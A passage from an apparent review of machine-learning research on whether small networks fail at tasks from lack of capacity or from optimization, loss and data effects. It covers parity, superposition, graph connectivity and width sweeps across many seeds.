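The researchers checked whether a poor learning rate caused the failure. With small vocabularies, most learning rates worked. As the vocabulary grew, the model became more sensitive to high rates, until no rate they tried made it converge properly. When given one symbol to continue, a model trained with a vocabulary of 16,384 symbols repeated it correctly, but one trained with 131,072 soon drifted to other symbols.

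They attribute the failure to the output layer. For each prediction, the loss produces one correction for every symbol in the vocabulary. Before reaching the rest of the network, these corrections pass through a matrix that compresses them into as many numbers as the model has internal dimensions. With the largest vocabulary, 131,072 corrections become 576 numbers. In several families of existing language models, they found that 95–99% of the gradient's magnitude is lost at this step.

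This compression may not account for the whole effect. Every SpamLang model trained on 41 million tokens, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary but only about 300 times with the largest. Some of the difficulty could come from having fewer examples of each symbol, which would also be a problem with training.

The researchers also trained models of about two billion parameters on ordinary text. The models shared the same main network but had output bottlenecks of between 32 and 4,096 dimensions. The model with the widest bottleneck reached the narrowest one's final loss 16 times faster. Capacity and optimization are harder to separate in this test because a narrow output layer also restricts which probabilities a model can assign to words. SpamLang avoids this problem because its correct predictions need only two dimensions.

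### Why gradient descent struggles with parity

For parity, the evidence goes beyond individual experiments. Researchers have proved that gradient descent fails across a wide range of networks and settings.

If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the parity of a subset S of the bits is the product of the bits in S. Slightly more than n random examples are usually enough to work out which of n bits belong to S, because the problem reduces to a set of linear equations. Gradient descent instead estimates, at each step, which small changes to the network would make its output correlate better with the target.

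With parity, gradient descent has almost no correlation to use. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero. If a function's average squared output is 1, its squared correlations with all 2^n parities of n bits therefore add up to 1, and their average is 2^(−n), or about one in a billion for 30 bits. So whatever the network currently computes, the gradient contains almost no information about which parity is the target.

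Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, turned this argument into a theorem. The theorem covers networks whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of n, trained by gradient descent with a tiny amount of random noise. For large n, such a network cannot learn to predict a randomly chosen parity even slightly better than guessing in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps.

Abbe and Sandon also trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units to decide whether the number of black squares in a 13 × 13 grid was odd or even, using 1,000 images. It fitted the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Since 1,000 examples are plenty for solving the linear equations, this failure doesn't show that there was too little data.

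A toy model usually has to learn one particular parity, a case that a theorem about randomly chosen parities doesn't cover. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, studied this case for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Such a network can compute the parity of a set S of input bits exactly with |S| + 1 neurons. Yet for any fixed S of sufficient size, noisy gradient descent from ordinary Gaussian starting weights needs a number of steps exponential in |S| to make meaningful progress, because the gradients are so small that training is little more than a random walk. Shoshani and Shamir note that "this failure is not due to lack of expressiveness". Extra width helped the XOR network, but here the theorem still applies unless the width is exponential in |S|.

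Like the capacity bounds, this theorem has large constants. It applies only from about 1,700 bits when the task is the parity of all the bits, the network has the minimum width, training lasts 1,000 steps, and the starting weights and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1. Shoshani and Shamir say that standard methods fail in practice at moderate sizes, but the evidence for those sizes is experimental. Gradient descent can learn parities of a few bits, sometimes after a long period without visible progress.

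The starting weights can determine whether training succeeds. In *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024), Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues compared two initializations of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network on the parity of all d bits. The network can reach perfect accuracy in a number of steps polynomial in d when each hidden weight starts at +1 or −1 at random, but with Gaussian starting weights it does no better than guessing within any polynomial number of steps.

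With weights of +1 and −1, the sum w·x determines how many bits differ from their corresponding weights. The input and the weights have the same parity exactly when that number is even. Each neuron's output therefore has a correlation of around 1/√d with the target, which is large enough for gradient descent to use. Gaussian weights multiply the bits by unequal amounts, so the sum no longer gives an exact count.

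Running more seeds would not help with the Gaussian initialization, because the initial weights would still come from the same unsuitable distribution. The remedy works for parities that include all or nearly all of the bits, but not when the numbers of included and excluded bits both grow with d.

### Do hints change the task?

Some of these fixes gave the network extra information during training. One could object that a model trained on worked steps has learned an easier task, so its success is not evidence that training caused the original failure.

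The objection that training failed is valid in some cases. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024), Kim and Suzuki study a one-layer transformer that must learn the parity of an unknown subset of k bits. They prove that when k grows in proportion to the input length and the training data gives only the final answers, gradient-based training with limited precision can fail for any polynomial number of steps. When they break the problem into a tree of two-bit parities and supply the correct value at each branch during training, the model learns the task in a single gradient update.

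However, this model also generates the intermediate values at test time, running k − 1 times to produce one answer. Its success does not show that the same transformer could compute the parity in a single run.

Bai and colleagues' multiplication model is different because the hints were gone by the end of training. Its final weights solve the original task in the original architecture, so the architecture has enough capacity, although training on questions and answers alone might still have failed.

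A later experiment shows that it can, at least in a somewhat larger model. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers on four-digit multiplication without intermediate answers. When they wrote the numbers in the usual way, accuracy was 1%, and the middle digits again never converged. When they put a space between digits, the three seeds reached 89%, 80% and 78%.

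Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces help because a transformer predicts each digit from the position before it. Without spaces, that position has to represent one digit while computing the next, whereas a space has no digit to represent. The researchers found that the model stored the carry at the spaces. When they copied the internal state at a space from one problem into another, the next digit changed to match the copied carry in up to 84% of cases for one of the middle columns.

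The spaced model's success shows that multiplication can be learned from final answers alone, without worked steps. It does not prove that the same weights could do the task without spaces, because the spaces give the transformer extra positions at which to compute and the researchers ran the unspaced format only once.

The order of the digits and the choice of examples also affect whether a model learns multiplication. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023), models could not learn to multiply long numbers if the training data contained too few problems with a one-digit factor. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024), Qiu, Li and colleagues changed a tiny transformer's training data and design, and it reached over 99.9% accuracy on five-digit multiplication.

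On the simpler task of multiplying by a single digit, Qiu and colleagues varied the number of attention heads and the order of the answer's digits. A model with six heads reached 91.2% when it wrote the digits in the usual order, while a model with two heads reached 96.3% when it wrote the units digit first, as people do on paper.

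## The case that the loss or the data did not call for the mechanism

Bai and colleagues' multiplication model had a high loss, and better training reduced it. Other toy models have about the lowest loss they can reach but still lack the mechanism researchers built them to study. The training data can also favour a shortcut over the general method researchers hoped to find.

Research on computation in superposition provides an unusually clean example, in which researchers twice revised their view of one small network while its width stayed at 50 neurons.

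### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model called compressed computation. It has one hidden layer of 50 ReLU neurons and takes 100 input features. Each feature is usually zero, and when it is active, its value is drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. For each feature x, the network must output x + ReLU(x). A shortcut connection around the neurons supplies the x, so the 50 neurons are left to compute 100 ReLU functions.

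The naive solution gives 50 of the features a neuron each and outputs zero for the other 50. An active feature is positive half the time, and x² averages 1/3 between 0 and 1, so ReLU(x)², the squared error from outputting zero, averages 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Half of the features have this error and the rest have none, so the average squared error per active feature is 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12, or about 0.083.

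Braun and colleagues' network reached a loss of about 0.06, and its weights did not favour any of the 100 features. It appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the advantage to the shortcut. The model first assigns each feature a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, and at the end it reads each feature back along the same direction. These directions are nearly perpendicular, but not exactly, so each feature comes back with small amounts of the others mixed in. The neurons can lower the loss by cancelling some of this contamination. In effect, they train on the labels

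y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the mixing matrix M adds a little of every other feature to each label.

Jai, Sara and colleagues trained the neurons directly on labels of this form, which let them choose M. A random M reproduced the original result. With M set to zero, the network did no better than a loss of 1/12. The loss fell almost linearly as they increased the entries of M from zero, but rose again when the entries became large. Weights they constructed from M by matrix factorization, without any training, also beat the naive solution.

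Braun and colleagues had suspected that the shortcut only helped with training. If so, good weights would exist for the clean task, and the failure at M = 0 would be an optimization failure. Jai and colleagues tested this by training a network on mixed labels and then on clean ones. The loss jumped to the naive level or above as soon as the labels changed, so the network had not learned a good solution to the clean task. This test could not rule out that some other set of weights would have been better.

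### Why squared error gives no reason to share neurons

One network could compute half of the features exactly and ignore the rest. Another could handle all the features equally but miss each by 1/√2 (about 0.707) when the signal has size 1.

| Average error | Half exact, half ignored | Every feature off by 0.707 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 | 0.707² = 0.5 |
| Fourth power | (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 | 0.707⁴ = 0.25 |

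The two networks have the same squared error, but the even-handed network has half the fourth-power error. For a general exponent q, its error is 2^(1 − q/2) times the other network's. Its error is therefore lower at every exponent above 2, by 16% at 2.5 and by a factor of eight at 8.

This comparison ignores interference. Features that share neurons also affect one another's outputs, including outputs that should be zero. The table does not show that 50 neurons can come within 0.707 of the signal on every feature when this interference counts as error.

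When only one feature is active at a time, interference can be accounted for exactly. The network's responses then form a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns, with a row for each feature and a column for each output. A ReLU network without biases responds in proportion to a positive input, so one grid covers positive inputs of every size. The perfect grid has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Because every response passes through 50 neurons, the actual grid has rank at most 50, meaning that all its rows are combinations of the same 50 rows. The Eckart–Young theorem implies that such a grid differs from the perfect one by a total squared error of at least 50, or 0.5 per feature.

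The naive solution has an error of exactly 0.5 per feature. So 1/12 is the lowest squared error that any 50 neurons without biases can reach on clean labels with one active feature. Superposition can match the naive solution but cannot improve on it. The argument does not cover inputs with several active features, but Jai and colleagues found that networks trained on one feature at a time behaved much like those trained with each feature active 1% of the time or less.

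Linda and Phil found the same tie by comparing specific arrangements, after squared error had spoiled some of Linda's superposition experiments. Their smallest example has three features, two dimensions and one feature active at a time, with a value of 1. A network that drops one feature makes an error of 1 in a third of cases, so its average squared error is 1/3. A network can instead point the three features in directions 120 degrees apart. With the best readout, the active feature then reads 2/3 instead of 1, and each inactive feature reads −1/3 instead of 0. The squares of these three errors also add up to 1/3. Their fourth powers add up to 1/27, a ninth of the average for the network that drops a feature.

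A tie also means that squared error does not discourage superposition, so a network may end up with something like it by chance. Linda and Phil trained small linear networks to squeeze three to five features into two dimensions, with five runs for each setting and loss. Under squared error, the arrangements followed no clear pattern, and some features landed almost on top of each other. Under the fourth-power loss, the networks avoided both positive and negative overlaps between features. A single run under squared error is therefore weak evidence about superposition, whether or not superposition appears.

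The tie also depends on a linear readout, which passes on any interference in full. Elhage and colleagues obtained superposition with a form of squared error, but the ReLU and bias on their networks' outputs filtered out some of the interference.

### Superposition at the same width

One comment under Jai and colleagues' write-up suggested a loss that "punishes outlier errors more". Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested such a loss in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the shortcut, so that M was zero, and kept 50 neurons and 100 features, each active 2% of the time. The network learned only half the features when trained on squared error, but learned all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. The naive solution's fourth-power loss was about 28 times higher than that network's.

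They also tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8. With every exponent above 2, the network spread its error almost evenly across features, with a standard deviation of 3% to 5% of the mean, compared with 100% under squared error. The simple comparison of two networks also shows the change happening at an exponent of 2.

The trained network resembles the six-neuron design for recognizing athletes, in which each name appears on several neurons' lists. Each feature has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that it activates strongly, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output layer recovers the features by approximately inverting this code. To check that the codewords identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons. For every pair of features whose codewords had the same number of neurons, the strongest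 output switched to the other feature.

They then designed their own codes and built networks from them, with only three adjustable numbers. The best of these networks had 1.12 times the loss of the trained network, so the description captures most of what the trained network learned. It leaves out the variation among the large weights, which improves performance for reasons they only partly understand.

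Fifty neurons are therefore enough for computation in superposition on this task, and a capacity limit cannot explain its absence from the earlier networks.

### Did squared-error training miss a better solution?

Optimization failure could still be the explanation. If the fourth-power network also had the lower squared error, training on squared error would have missed better weights available at the same width.

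Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's paper does not settle this. In its chart of squared errors, the fourth-power network does far better than the naive solution, but the chart covers only cases where the feature in question is positive. It omits the error from spillover onto outputs that should be zero, and nearly all outputs should be zero at any moment.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, repeated the experiment with each feature active 1% of the time and measured the squared error over all outputs. They trained five networks with each loss. Dividing their figures by 0.01 gives the error per active feature:

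| Network | Squared error, all outputs | Per active feature |
|---|---|---|
| Naive solution (calculated) | 0.000833 | 0.083 |
| Trained on squared error | 0.000830 | 0.083 |
| Trained on fourth-power error | 0.00119 | 0.119 |

The network with superposition is 43% worse on squared error, the measure used in the original training. That training had already reached the naive level, which is the best possible when one feature is active at a time, so superposition was not a better solution that training failed to find. It was absent because the training objective did not favor it.

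The spillover accounts for the size of the gap. Borobia and colleagues prove a lower bound on interference in a linear readout. For 100 features and 50 neurons, if each feature's own output has strength c, the squared spillover onto the other 99 outputs is on average at least c². The total error per feature is then at least

(1 − c)² + c²

which is lowest at c = 0.5, where it equals the naive solution's 0.5. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network has a strength of about 0.81, which makes the total at least 0.69. Multiplying by 1/6, the average squared signal, gives 0.115, close to the measured 0.119. (Their network trained on inputs twice as dense, so the match is only approximate.) The fourth-power loss accepts this exchange because it counts many small spillovers as much less serious than one large miss.

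Which network is better depends on its purpose. Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the networks could identify exactly which features were on. With three features on, the fourth-power networks were right in every trial. The squared-error networks were right only 49% of the time when only one was on, about what would be expected from a network that ignores half the features.

With squared error, increasing the number of neurons and features together did not help. Borobia and colleagues trained networks with 50, 100, 200 and 400 neurons, always with twice as many features, and calculated how many features could be active at once before at least one became impossible to detect reliably with a linear rule. That number never exceeded 1 with squared error, while with the fourth-power loss it rose from 4 at the smallest width to 10 at the largest.

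Untrained networks with random weights reached 3 and 8 at the same two widths. Any well-spread code therefore provides much of the fourth-power networks' ability to keep features apart, and training improves it modestly. A researcher who measures only how evenly a network spreads its features could mistake random weights for a learned mechanism.

The opposite mistake is to overlook a mechanism because it has an unexpected form. *Compressed Computation*, by Adam Newgas, shares its name with Braun and colleagues' model but studies the Universal-AND problem, computing the AND of every pair of inputs. Theorists had proposed sparse codes for this problem, with each input using a small random set of neurons. Newgas's trained model instead developed dense circuits, which spread the computation across the neurons. Someone looking only for sparse codes would have recorded a negative result, even though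 the network computed the ANDs another way.

### Training examples beyond the network's reach

Data can keep a network from learning a mechanism even when the loss is suitable. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a transformer receives a table of a graph's edges and must decide, for every pair of nodes, whether a path connects them.

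Two-layer transformers trained on random graphs with 20 nodes got nearly every new graph of the same kind completely right. They got almost none right when the graphs were made of two separate chains of ten nodes, or of two separate cliques (groups in which every node connects to every other). Neither an extensive hyperparameter search nor adding layers fixed this.

Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve connectivity on every graph with a diameter of up to 3^L, where the diameter is the longest of the shortest paths between connected nodes. Their model stores each layer's output separately instead of adding it to the previous ones. The proof uses an explicit set of weights. Each attention layer multiplies three copies of its input, and if a table records which nodes lie within k steps of each other, multiplying three copies of it gives the nodes within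 3k steps. One layer therefore reaches three steps, and two layers reach nine. A chain of ten nodes has a diameter of nine, so the two-layer model could have solved the chains.

They also prove that the limit is tight for models with no negative weights, because every such L-layer model fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1. In experiments that allowed negative weights, simplified two-layer models were over 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer models on pairs up to 27 steps apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. Ordinary two-layer transformers had the same cut-off of 9 steps.

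The trained models relied on a shortcut based on how many edges each node has. In a random graph, two nodes that both have many edges are probably connected. This rule fails on two separate cliques, because every node has many edges but half of the possible links are missing.

Suppose a training graph contains two nodes ten steps apart. The correct answer is "connected", but a two-layer model that follows paths can reach only nine steps and gives the pair a score of zero. Counting edges can raise that score, so training on the pair moves the weights toward the shortcut of counting edges. Training on graphs in separate pieces moves the weights away from it, because there the shortcut connects nodes that have no path between them. Ye and colleagues prove, for the simplified model and under further assumptions about its weights and loss, that the balance between these two effects determines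 which method training strengthens. The shortcut dies out when graphs within the model's reach dominate the data, and it grows when a significant share of the data is connected graphs beyond that reach.

They tested this by removing every graph with a diameter above nine and retraining the ordinary two-layer transformer. It now solved the two-chain graphs and improved on the cliques. The architecture had not changed, so its size could not have caused the original failure on the chains.

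Capacity still mattered indirectly. The model was large enough for the test graphs but too small for some of the training graphs, which disrupted the method it needed for the rest. But the simplified model still made perfect predictions on chains when only a small proportion of its training graphs were beyond its capacity.

Examples beyond the model's reach cannot explain every failure in these experiments. With 20 nodes, no path is longer than 19 steps, and a three-layer model can reach 27, so no graph is too large for it. Yet the deeper models failed too. Ye and colleagues' other experiments suggest that data can also be too easy. One-layer models, which can reach three steps, did not generalize to longer chains when trained only on graphs with a diameter of up to two. The best results came from training data that included graphs at the limit and none above it. Adding a layer raises the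 limit, so the same data may then contain too few graphs near it.

### Functions that random transformers almost never compute

An architecture can also make some functions much less likely than others before training begins. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues use this idea to explain why transformers struggle to learn parity even though weights that compute it exist (*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, 2026).

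Kozachinskiy and colleagues' proof about parity uses sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all strings. Kövér and colleagues instead consider how many strings have each sensitivity value. No string has sensitivity zero for parity, but most do for majority, the task of deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, because a single flip changes that answer only when the counts are close.

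They prove that a transformer with randomly drawn weights almost surely has many such strings. If it has L layers and width D, then with probability 1 the number of strings with sensitivity zero is at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

for every sufficiently large length N. Parity has none, so the weights that compute it at all lengths occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights, just as a line has no area in a plane. In this sense, parity is representable but practically absent among random transformers.

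The bias toward having strings of sensitivity zero comes from the architecture, not just from most functions having them. A function whose answers were each chosen by a coin flip would have at least one such string about 63% of the time, while a random transformer has one with probability 1 when the strings are long enough.

Kövér and colleagues conclude that functions without these strings are "provably unlearnable" for long enough inputs, but their theorem concerns random weights. Training does not choose weights at random, and it can reach weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. Kövér and colleagues answer with a Bayesian argument that if a function has zero probability before any data arrives, no amount of data can raise it. They acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian inference, so the argument makes the link to trained networks plausible but does not prove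 it.

The theorem also applies only to very long strings. For a transformer with four layers and a width of 256, the size that Altabaa and colleagues trained, the exponent is 26.875. Up to a length of 206 bits, N^26.875 is larger than the number of strings, so the guarantee cannot begin before 207 bits and may begin much later. At any single length, weights that compute parity with some margin still compute it after a small enough change, so they occupy some volume in weight space, although it may be tiny.

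Transformers usually include layer normalization, which rescales the numbers at each position by dividing by their spread, with a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that if this constant is above zero, no fixed set of weights can keep computing any function with a set margin of confidence as strings grow, unless the function gives every string the same answer. The zero-volume result applies to the more favorable case in which the constant is zero.

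Their experiments support the claim of a general bias toward low sensitivity. Transformers with random weights had sensitivities heavily concentrated near zero under all four initialization schemes they tried, and some of this bias remained after training. The models reliably learned majority but failed to learn parity.

Transformers also learned FIRST, a function that returns the first bit of the string. Flipping that bit always changes the answer, so FIRST has no strings of sensitivity zero, and the theorem rules it out for long inputs just as it rules out parity. The theorem alone therefore cannot explain why transformers learned FIRST and not parity at the moderate lengths in the experiments. The difference fits better with average sensitivity, which is 1 for FIRST and N for parity, and with the nearly uninformative gradient that parity gives to gradient descent.

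Parity also differs from compressed computation in that its training objective favors the mechanism, since weights that computed parity would have a much lower loss than a network that guesses. If such weights exist, failing to learn parity is an optimization failure, possibly caused by the architecture's bias.

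## Does a width sweep measure capacity?

Few theorems prove that a particular small network is too small for a task, so researchers who suspect a capacity limit usually run a width sweep. They train the same architecture at several widths and take the smallest width that succeeds as the size the task requires.

Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, ran a width sweep on networks that tell two handwritten digits apart. Each network had one hidden layer of 2 to 64 neurons, and Kumar trained three seeds at each width. A width was enough if the networks scored high and trained stably across seeds. Separating 0 from 1 took four neurons, while separating 4 from 9, which look more alike, took 12 to 24. Kumar calls the smallest sufficient width the minimum capacity for each task, and treats large differences between seeds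 as a sign that a network is too small.

Every seed at a given width has the same L*(w), the lowest loss any weights can reach, so capacity alone cannot explain why some seeds do well and others badly. On two of the digit pairs, networks with fewer than eight neurons sometimes scored well. Those networks probably had the capacity, but training did not reliably find good weights. On the pair 4 and 9, networks with 12 neurons also did better than networks with 16. Kumar used the highest of the six learning rates searched because it gave the best results at every width, so an even higher rate might have moved the thresholds.

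Success at a larger width has two possible explanations. A wider network can represent more functions, so L*(w) may have dropped below the target. It also starts with more random features, some of which may already be close to useful ones, so training can find a solution more easily. Brutzkus and Globerson's XOR network needed extra neurons only to make training easier, so a width sweep would have overestimated the width needed to represent the function.

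### More neurons, more lucky starts

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studies this second effect of width using sparse parity. The input has n bits, the label is the parity of k of them, and the network must learn which k from a limited set of examples. Five ReLU neurons can compute the parity of any four bits, so when n is 50 and k is 4, even a very narrow network has the capacity. It is harder to find the right four bits among the 230,300 possible sets.

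Edelman and colleagues prove a lower bound for gradient descent whose gradients may contain small worst-case errors. To learn every parity with a given success probability, training needs roughly

parameters × steps × examples > ½ × possible sets × success probability

Network size, training examples and training steps can substitute for one another, so a larger network may need fewer examples or steps. A researcher can also keep all three small and try many seeds, accepting that each has a low probability of success.

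They also show how extra width can help. In their construction, each neuron starts with s of its weights set to 1 and the rest to 0. A wider network is more likely to have a neuron whose s inputs include all k bits that matter. Learning then only requires picking k bits out of s, which takes on the order of s^(k−1) examples instead of n^(k−1). With s = 11 in the 50-bit task, that is about 1,300 instead of 125,000.

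The chance that a given neuron is lucky is

11/50 × 10/49 × 9/48 × 8/47 ≈ 1/698

and the chance that a network has at least one lucky neuron rises quickly with width:

| Width | Chance of at least one lucky neuron |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 76% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

Suppose that training succeeds exactly when the network has a lucky neuron. A researcher who tries one seed at each of these widths then has a 65% chance of seeing failures at 10 and 100 and successes at 1,000 and 10,000. That would look like a capacity threshold of several hundred neurons, for a task that five neurons can do. (The theorem itself requires a width larger by an unspecified constant, so the table shows the shape of the effect and not the actual widths.)

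In their experiments, Edelman and colleagues varied the network's width from 10 to 100,000 and the number of training examples from 100 to a million, using the same hyperparameters at every width. They ran each combination 50 times in the sweep they highlight. Wider networks succeeded more often, learned from fewer examples and took fewer steps, whether their starting weights were ordinary or sparse.

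The narrowest width that worked depended on the size of the dataset. Adding examples does not change which functions a network can represent, so if the width threshold moves when a researcher adds data, the threshold is at least partly due to training.

### Hundreds of seeds at each size

Most sweeps use too few seeds to show how the success probability changes with size. But in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from 200 seeds per size on addition and 250 per size on counting. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. One sweep fixed the number of layers at six and varied the number of attention heads, each of which added 64 to the width. Another fixed the number of heads at eight and varied the number of layers.

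At many model sizes, the results clustered at either high or low accuracy. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from the low cluster to the high one. But the share of runs that reached at least 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, with one jump between two and three layers.

A sweep with one seed per size can hide this. On the counting task, with the same data and hyperparameters, seed 93 produced a sudden breakthrough as size increased, while seed 205 produced an almost straight line. A seed's starting weights at one size have no meaningful relation to those at another, so each point is effectively a fresh draw. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any token of the answer, so they were not just a product of all-or-nothing scoring.

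One study places the minimum capacity for addition at three layers or two heads, the smallest sizes at which highly successful runs appear. Most seeds succeed only at sizes well above these. This rule is better than requiring most seeds to succeed, but it gives only an upper limit on the size required. None of the six-layer models with one head could add the longer numbers, which makes a capacity limit plausible, but other training settings might have produced a success.

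The evidence for a capacity limit is stronger on counting, where a model receives two numbers and must list every number from the first to the second. One-layer models learned this almost perfectly on the training lengths, up to 30, but failed at length 60 at every width tested, so extra width did not make up for the missing layers. Even so, this is a data failure, and only a proof could show that no one-layer weights implement a better rule.

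With four layers, the share of successful counting runs first fell and then rose as the models got wider. A capacity limit cannot cause the fall, because L*(w) never rises with width. Among the successful runs, average performance kept improving with width. One possible cause of the fall is that Zhao and colleagues used the same learning rate for all widths, although the best learning rate often changes with width.

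They found similar clusters in pretrained language models. They randomly reinitialized the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models, then trained the models further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group almost never gave a valid answer, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher.

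When exam questions made up more than 20% of the data, all 80 runs of the smaller model also learned the answer format. Without this finding, the earlier results could suggest that half a billion parameters are barely enough to learn it.

Zhao and colleagues may attribute too much to capacity in an experiment where they trained small transformers to turn English statements into questions, which requires moving the main verb's auxiliary to the front. Six-layer models usually learned this rule perfectly, while three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy. The researchers conclude that three layers lack the capacity to learn a systematic rule, but they also mention that "few seeds" reached 100%. If even one three-layer model did, three layers are enough to learn the rule.

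### How much a string of failures rules out

Suppose a training recipe succeeds with probability p. The chance that n independent seeds all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success probability that n failures leave open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Seeds, all of which failed | 95% upper bound on success probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
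| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |

A recipe that works more often than not can still fail three times. Wei's smallest multiplication network, with 81 parameters, succeeded on three of ten seeds. If Wei had run only three of those ten, chosen at random, there would have been a 29% chance that all three would fail.

Comparing two widths takes more seeds than one might expect. For example, all three seeds might fail at one width and all three succeed at the next larger one. If width made no difference and three of the six runs were bound to succeed, the successes could fall in 20 equally likely ways, one of which puts all three at the larger width. The clearest result that three seeds per width can give would therefore still have a 5% chance of occurring. With four seeds per width, the chance of the equivalent result drops to 1 in 70.

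However many seeds fail, the upper bound on the success probability stays above zero, and any success probability above zero means that suitable weights exist. The bound also applies only to the training settings that produced the failures. For Zhao and colleagues' one-head addition models, 200 failures give an upper bound of 1.5% at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 30,000 training steps. The success probability could be much higher at another learning rate.

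### Attention heads as separate searches

Widening a transformer can mean adding attention heads or making each head larger. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that these two changes have different effects.

They began with Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. One test was to complete a repeated string of numbers. All ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but at smaller sizes some succeeded and others never did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average. Each test used a single prompt, so a small model's success shows that its size is enough for that prompt, but not necessarily for repetition in general.

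When a model learned one of these tasks, it improved abruptly, as some of its heads began to attend to the relevant tokens. Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint before the change and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the improvement. The earlier checkpoint had the same architecture and was mainly missing the right attention patterns.

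The researchers trained small transformers on tasks with known patterns to study how models find them. In the linear map task, a model receives 16 random bits and must output 16 more, each the parity of three particular input bits. A one-layer model with width 128 and eight heads learned this in sudden steps. In one step, two heads together located the three input bits for one of the outputs.

The task became harder when each output depended on about half of the inputs. With eight relevant bits out of 16, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers gave it a hint by raising the attention scores between each output and its relevant inputs, it converged in under 1,000 steps. In a second task, each cell of a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, the model was stuck for 10,000 steps, and a similar hint cut the initial plateau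 to about 100 steps.

This hint adds a term to the attention scores, unlike the worked steps that Bai and colleagues phased out during training, so the successful runs do not prove that the original architecture has weights that solve the task. It very likely does for the 16-bit task. Each 16-dimensional head can produce any 16 × 16 table of attention scores, provided the model encodes each position independently. One head could therefore supply the same pattern as the hint, and the 512 neurons that follow are more than enough to compute a parity from its output.

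Baherwani and colleagues then found that adding heads of a fixed size consistently lowered the final loss on both tasks. They also divided a fixed total width of 128 into different numbers of heads, from one head with 128 dimensions to 128 heads with one dimension each. The 128 one-dimensional heads learned quickly on the linear map task, but on the row task they were much slower than a smaller number of larger heads.

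The researchers suggest that training searches for a useful pattern separately in each head, so adding heads raises the chance of finding one. Edelman and colleagues described neurons in much the same way. Some tasks also need heads of a certain size. In the row task, the model must infer from earlier rows which of many update rules applies, and a one-dimensional head has little room for that information. A sweep that reports only total width mixes the effect of the number of heads with the effect of their size.

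One layer reliably solved the linear map task, but models with 8 or 12 layers failed to solve it within 10,000 steps. The deeper models did not lack capacity, and neither did the deeper image classifiers that He and colleagues studied. On the row task with 64 possible rules, however, training did not solve the task with one layer, and every increase in depth helped.

### When more scale does not seem to help

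If a small model fails because it lacks capacity, a large enough one should succeed. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) found a task on which larger models seemed to do no better. Each input lists a directed graph's edges, a start vertex and a goal vertex, and the transformer must name the next vertex on a path from start to goal. Saparov and colleagues generated almost unlimited training examples and designed them so that simple shortcuts would not work.

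Small transformers could learn the task. A six-layer model with 16 hidden dimensions, plus those used to encode each token's identity and position, became nearly perfect on graphs of up to 41 vertices after 883 million examples. For each vertex, the model stored a set of reachable vertices, and it merged these sets from layer to layer. Each layer can double the distance covered, so six layers can in principle search 64 steps ahead, which is longer than any path in a 41-vertex graph.

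In the first scaling experiment, the researchers kept the model at eight layers and the same hidden size while increasing the size of the graphs, and trained 14 seeds for each graph size. After 236 million examples, the share of seeds that had learned the task fell toward zero as the graphs grew. Capacity cannot explain the failures on graphs of up to 41 vertices, because a shallower model had already succeeded on them with nearly four times as many examples. For larger graphs, even if all 14 seeds failed, the chance of success within that many examples could still be as high as 19%.

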